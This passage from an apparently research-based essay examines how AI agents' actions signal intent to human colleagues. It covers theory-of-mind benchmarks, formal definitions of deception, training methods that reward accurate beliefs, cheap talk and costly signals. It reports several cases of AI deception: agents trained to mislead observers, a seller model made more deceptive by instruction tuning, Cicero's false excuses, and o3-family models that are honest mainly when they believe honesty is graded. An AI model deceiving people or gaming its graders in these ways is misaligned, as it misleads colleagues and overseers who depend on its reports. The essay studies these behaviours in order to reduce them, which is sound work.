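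*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on the same tasks. Small groups of agents had to move objects around a simulated house. Each agent had private information and could enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew. The table gives average success rates over three attempts for four of the seven models.

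| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that on the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, while the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. This overstates the gap because it compares a perfect record with an average. On average, the seven models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. Those rates were low partly because the task generator worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models completed tasks at a higher rate than they answered belief questions correctly.

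The researchers judged that 37 of the 40 failures they examined were failures to manage who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge as planned but neglected how this affected what its teammates believed. It never told the ones who needed to know that the fridge was open.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations for such gaps. A model may lack the ability to work out what others believe. It may have the ability but not use it unless the situation prompts it to. Or it may represent what others believe without that affecting which action it chooses.

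If a model has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, asking it to think about other people before it acts should help, as private reflection on unwanted reactions did in Elbaum and Panter's wargame. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested an agent that had to work out what a person wanted from unclear requests such as "Can you get that?" and then help them reach a gem behind locked doors. Versions based on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants.

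That comparison favoured the models because their prompt included seven worked examples of the reasoning, while people got only the information in a more basic version of the prompt. The agent also had to infer what the person wanted, which is easier than predicting what the person would infer from the agent's actions.

Telling a model what people believe is not always enough. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini scenes such as one where someone asks a friend to open a window with a broken handle. They varied who knew about the handle and asked the model to choose the friend's next action from four options. It often chose wrongly, and telling it what the characters believed about each other's beliefs brought no clear improvement, so its mistakes can't be explained only by a failure to consider beliefs. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones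 may do much better.

In Kwon's experiment with people who wanted recognition for their work, the model responded better after Kwon altered its internal state, which supports the third explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes a similar test in which researchers would alter a model's representation of another player's belief during a game such as Hanabi and see whether its next move changed. Researchers could run the same test in a scenario with a colleague and a locked file.

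Training could in principle fix any of the three problems, but only if the skill carries over to new situations. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that reinforcement learning did not produce a skill that carried over in small models. A high benchmark score after training is therefore weak evidence of a good reader model unless the benchmark includes new kinds of situation as well as new observers.

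A language model could also use a conventional program for part of this task. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model reads a description of a situation and builds a small model of the agent in it, with only the goals, beliefs and costs that matter there. The method can then infer which mental states would explain the agent's actions.

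An agent could use the same method on itself by describing its planned action as a colleague would see it and calculating what she would infer. The method assumes that people expect others to act efficiently, as Dragan and Srinivasa's formula did. The description would need to include the motives the colleague might consider. If the agent left out hostility because it knew it wasn't hostile, the calculation could never predict that she would suspect it.

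## Does skill at signalling help honesty or deception, and can a misreading be repaired?

An agent that can predict what people will conclude from its actions can use that skill to avoid misleading them or to mislead them on purpose. *AI Deception* (2025) describes a branch of reinforcement learning that trains agents to mislead. The agents pick actions that fit several possible goals, so that an observer can't tell which one they are pursuing.

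There is some evidence that the same training can make a model more deceptive in one task and less deceptive in another. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models play roles such as a seller who wants a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist who wants a patient to live healthily. They measured how far each conversation moved the listener, another language model, away from the truth. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with and without extra training to follow instructions. The training raised the seller's score for misleading the buyer from 0.20 to 0.67 and lowered the nutritionist's score for misleading the patient from 0.52 to 0.33.

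A seller can gain by hiding that a property has no garage, while a nutritionist gains little from false advice. But in a bargaining game, where misleading the other side should also be useful, the training left the score at 0.31. So incentives are probably only part of the explanation.

### What counts as deception

In 2023, Francis Ward and co-authors proposed a definition of deception that researchers can apply to machines. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, present it, an agent S deceives a target T about a claim if

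1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the claim, and it is false, and
3. S does not believe the claim.

Intention means the same here as in Ward and colleagues' later work. T believes a claim when she acts as she would if she saw that it was true, and would have acted differently if she had seen that it was false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It earns 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. T wants to attack only a weak S, but sees only whether S defends or retreats. If a weak S retreats, T attacks and S earns 1. If it defends, T holds back and S earns 2. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and earn 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. T wrongly believes S is strong, and S has deceived T without making a statement.

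Even when deception involves statements, they needn't be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a game character that misled other language-model agents. Misdirection, such as true statements with a misleading slant, accounted for 95.8% of its successful deceptions. A program that only checked facts would miss such statements.

Under this definition, whether the agent deceived its colleague by locking the file depends on why it acted. Suppose she wrongly concludes that the agent is hostile. If the agent never considered her, it has not deceived her, because her reaction was no part of its reason for locking the file. This agrees with the standard view in philosophy, summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), that deception requires intention, so someone can mislead by accident without deceiving.

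An agent that foresaw her alarm and did nothing to relieve it is a harder case. Suppose it could send her a note explaining the lock. If the note takes effort and her absence is worth nothing to the agent, its silence isn't deceptive. But if the note is free and her absence is worth 1, because she would otherwise interrupt, silence earns 1 and the note earns 0. If she were certain to stay away anyway, the note would also earn 1 and silence would gain the agent nothing, so it kept quiet to keep her away. It has therefore deceived her, even though the lock was innocent. Payne's models would probably count as deceptive too, since some of them hoped to benefit from accidents they never explained.

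Finally, suppose the agent could have converted the file just as well without a lock, and locked it only to frighten her off. It would have had no use for the lock if she were certain to stay away, so this is deception from the start.

Others define deception differently. Abdulhai and colleagues note that some philosophers count letting a person continue in a false belief as deception. Park and colleagues, who criticised Cicero, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require intention, so it could cover an agent that innocently alarms people every time it locks a file. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such a broad definition helps classify risks but is too coarse to explain why a model did something.

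The 2023 definition also has a gap, because it requires S to intend T's decision but not her false belief. Suppose the agent politely asks the colleague to stay out of the file, and she agrees only because she wrongly thinks the agent is hostile. The agent wanted her to stay out, her false belief explains why she did, and the agent doesn't share that belief. All three conditions hold, although the agent did nothing to frighten her. Requiring S to intend the false belief as well would close the gap.

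### Training an agent not to mislead

If developers penalise an agent for looking hostile, they reward favourable beliefs, whether or not these are true. They could instead reward accurate beliefs by scoring each action a as

u(a) − w × |b(a) − t|

where u(a) is the task payoff, b(a) is the observer's belief that the agent is hostile, and w is the weight on accuracy. The truth, t, is 1 for a hostile agent and 0 for a benign one.

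In the file example, locking gives a reward of 10 and leaves the colleague with a belief of 0.4 that the agent is hostile, while converting a copy gives a reward of 9 and leaves that belief at 0.05. With w set to 10, a benign agent scores 6 for locking and 8.5 for copying, so it copies. A hostile agent scores 4 for locking and −0.5 for copying, so it locks the file, which rightly makes the colleague more suspicious. A reward for favourable beliefs would have taught both agents to copy.

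The two rewards are identical for a benign agent, so training has to include cases where the truth is unwelcome, such as when an agent has damaged a file.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested this approach by training a small Llama model to play the house seller with a penalty for misleading the buyer. It scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The researchers say performance did not drop significantly, and results varied a lot between conversations, but a loss of about a quarter could matter to a real seller. Further training on a filtered set of conversations gave a score of 0.25 for misleading the buyer and reduced task reward very little. Telling a larger Llama model to be truthful left its score at 0.75.

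The researchers knew the truth about each house, but it is much harder to establish whether an agent is hostile. Rewarding accurate beliefs would also encourage a negotiating agent to reveal its client's limit, so developers would have to decide which beliefs to reward.

An agent might also be honest only when it expects someone to measure its honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared earlier and later training versions from OpenAI's o3 family. Researchers trained some copies to believe that their grader rewarded honesty, and others to believe it rewarded completing the task. Which belief a copy was given affected the later version's willingness to lie much more than the earlier version's.

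Sahbane and colleagues instead tried forbidding deceptive policies. Their program starts with a policy the researchers know is safe. When the program finds a better policy, it checks that policy against the definition of deception in every possible situation, and adopts it only if the policy never deceives. In the war game, the agent learned to retreat when it was weak.

In their other game, S knew which of three numbers was correct and sent a number to T, which had to bet on one. S usually gained when T bet correctly, but one time in ten it could gain more if T made a particular wrong bet. With the check in place, S learned to report the correct number every time.

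Both games lasted one move, and T's policy was fixed. Checking every situation soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no facts about an office give more than a million combinations. The check would also allow an innocent lock, because such a lock isn't deceptive.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving things like people's beliefs out of the agent's objective. The agent calculates its reward as if those beliefs had developed as they would have after some default action, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

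In their example, an agent can walk the long way to an ice cream for a reward of 1. Or it can push a person off a narrow path into a river and take the short way for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path takes the long way. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, such an agent would have no incentive to create a false belief, but it might exploit one that arose by accident.

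This method also prevents useful influence. When Sahbane and colleagues tried it in the game with three numbers, the agent learned nothing, because it could earn a reward only by influencing T. The method can also leave harmful side effects in place. In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues used it to slow the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but the tastes still drifted because users became more interested in whatever they saw.

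Leaving observers' beliefs out of the reward brings back the original problem of unintended signals. The file-converting agent would ignore the colleague's suspicion and lock the file, just like an agent trained without observers. Of these methods, only rewarding accurate beliefs discourages innocent misreadings, so it seems the best starting point, perhaps with an added check for deception.

### When an apology is cheap talk

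Suppose the agent has already locked the file, and the colleague thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the agent is hostile. The agent could send her a message, but this would be cheap talk, which is free to send and binds no one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants something slightly different. In its model, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth.

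Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, gives a version of the model where both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. Suppose a conversion takes up to an hour, with every length equally likely. The colleague wants to leave the file alone for exactly as long as the job takes, while the agent wants 6 minutes more. If she believed exact figures, the agent would add 6 minutes to each.

The agent can still credibly tell her whether the job will take more or less than 18 minutes. If it says less, she allows 9 minutes, and if it says more, she allows 39. An agent with an 18-minute job wants 24 minutes, which is equally far from 9 and 39. Agents with shorter jobs therefore prefer to say less, and agents with longer jobs prefer to say more. In general, if the agent wants an extra share b of the hour, the dividing point is 0.5 − 2b hours. If it wants 15 extra minutes or more, it can't tell her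 anything useful.

An apology is worse still, because benign and hostile agents want the same response from her. If apologising is free, both types do it:

P(hostile | apology) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for groups that might fight and lose nothing by sending each other messages. If one type of group loses even slightly more than another by sending a message, the message can again convey some information.

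People often respond to apologies anyway. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an apology with an explanation is among the most effective ways for a robot to regain trust after a failure. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) also found that chatbot users generally prefer apologies that explain what went wrong. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results across studies, including one in which no strategy restored trust to its original level, though the robot in that study kept making mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective with repetition, and that a broken promise can damage trust more than a simpler repair would have.

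Most of this research concerns real failures and measures trust, which is a good outcome only if the machine is trustworthy. Cicero's excuses often kept its partners' support even when the excuses were false.

Cheap talk also affects how language models behave towards each other. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between small models. When the agents could exchange a sentence before each move, they switched moves between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages. They also cooperated more and earned more. Much of the drop in switching came from two models that otherwise alternated almost mechanically, so it doesn't show that the agents had learned whom to trust. An agent can exploit this responsiveness by promising to cooperate and then breaking its promise, a problem that *Byzantine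 Cheap Talk* (2026) studies.

An explanation is more useful than a bare apology if the colleague can check it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes pairing explanations with a limited amount of checking. Suppose a hostile agent gains 2 points if the colleague believes a false explanation and loses 8 if she catches it. The agent then loses points on average if she checks more than one explanation in five.

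### Amends that only a benign agent would make

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models how education can show employers that a worker is able, because getting an education is harder for less able workers. An act that shows something about a person in this way is called a costly signal.

Suppose the agent unlocks the file, lets the colleague finish and redoes the conversion overnight, which lowers its payoff by 3. Regaining her trust is worth 5 to a benign agent, which expects to work with her for months. It is worth only 2 to a hostile agent, which expects her to discover soon that it is hostile.

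| Agent | Value of her trust | Cost of making amends | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hostile | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Only a benign agent makes amends, so when she sees it do so, her probability that it is hostile falls from 0.4 to 0. This works if making amends has a cost between 2 and 5. Below 2 both types would make amends, and above 5 neither would. In practice, some hostile agents might miscalculate and make amends anyway. If one in ten did, her probability would fall to about 0.06.

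The signal fails if her trust is worth more to a hostile agent than to a benign one. She might respond to the amends by giving the agent wider permissions, which a hostile agent could value more because it plans to abuse them. If her trust is worth 6 to a hostile agent and 5 to a benign one, any sacrifice large enough to deter the hostile agent also deters the benign one.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders use. They can sink costs by incurring them up front, as when they mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they suffer only if they don't follow through. Redoing the conversion is a sunk cost. The agent would tie its hands by arranging to lose its access if it ever locked the file again.

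In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war. Tying its hands could also cause problems for the agent if a later conversion needed a lock. Hammond and colleagues warn that credible commitments by AI systems can prevent people from correcting a mistake and make extortion easier.

Another option is to make the harmful act impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of AI, calls this a foreclosure guarantee. An administrator could remove the agent's permission to lock the colleague's files. The colleague could then stop worrying about locked files without deciding whether the agent was hostile.

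### Agents that can be copied or reset

A person who redoes a night's work loses sleep, but an agent uses computing time that its owner pays for. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI systems can dilute costly signals because they can produce the appearance of competence with little effort. Copying lowers the cost per agent further. If a hostile operator spends 3 on developing a convincing way to make amends and a thousand copies use it, each copy's share is 0.003, far less than the 2 it could gain.

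Reputation is also weaker when an agent can start again under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can keep working honestly or cheat once and restart with a worse record. Leaving aside the costs of honest work, it cheats if

gain from cheating > value of lost reputation + cost of restarting + forfeited deposit.

Suppose an agent gains 20 by cheating. If it would lose a reputation worth 30, it stays honest. But if it can rebuild its reputation quickly, losing only 4 plus a restart cost of 1, it cheats unless it would also forfeit a deposit of at least 15. A good reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat, because clients trust the agent with more. Deposits discourage cheating, but they also make honest work more expensive.

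In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reputation in a real open registry that listed more than 170,000 AI agents across three blockchains by May 2026. Someone could fabricate or destroy an agent's reputation for a median cost of under six cents. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as apparently coordinated fake identities. Removing those reviewers' feedback left 16%, 78% and 87% of rated agents on the three blockchains with no valid feedback. Some flags may be wrong, but the low cost of faking a reputation is reason enough not to rely on one.

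The agent behind a lasting name can still change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swapped models among the threats to agent identity, along with owners who deny responsibility for their agents' actions. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that standard reputation methods assume stable identities and don't deal with replaced code.

Copying can also help an honest agent. If a thousand copies follow the same policy, each one's record is evidence about the others, so a colleague could learn in a day what might take years to learn about a person. But she would need proof that they were copies.

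### Giving the colleague something to check

Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to a verified human principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A hundred endorsements from one owner's agents would then count as one. *SAGA* (2025) describes a registration scheme in which only users can register agents, so an agent's copy of itself inherits the original's identity and limits. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats doing this without a central registrar as an open problem, because methods that prove someone is a unique human don't transfer to software.

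If the agent's identity is verified, the colleague knows who is responsible for it, but not why it locked the file. She could see from a log that someone asked for a conversion, and that the agent locked the file, started the conversion straight away, and unlocked the file when it finished. The log is good evidence only if the agent can't edit it and a hostile agent's log would usually look different.

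Advance notice lets her save her work before the lock, and it can also be informative. Suppose that, among agents that lock the file, 90% of benign ones give notice and 30% of hostile ones do, since most hostile agents prefer surprise. A lock with notice then gives

P(hostile | lock with notice) = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

That is below the 0.3 at which she has the agent's permissions cut. A lock without notice raises her belief to 0.82, so once agents normally give notice, an agent that forgets to do so sends another unintended signal.

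*When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of a building in a simulated emergency.

A human contact can answer questions that the agent can't. They can also withdraw an instruction that is causing trouble, which is what the agents with clashing programming tasks needed. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) suggests that robots should ask for human confirmation after repeated errors, perhaps as few as two.

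But an agent that doesn't know it has alarmed anyone has no reason to apologise, make amends or call for help. If the colleague took the lock as a threat, she may quietly stay away from the file for good. The agent's owner would have to notice this and ask her why.
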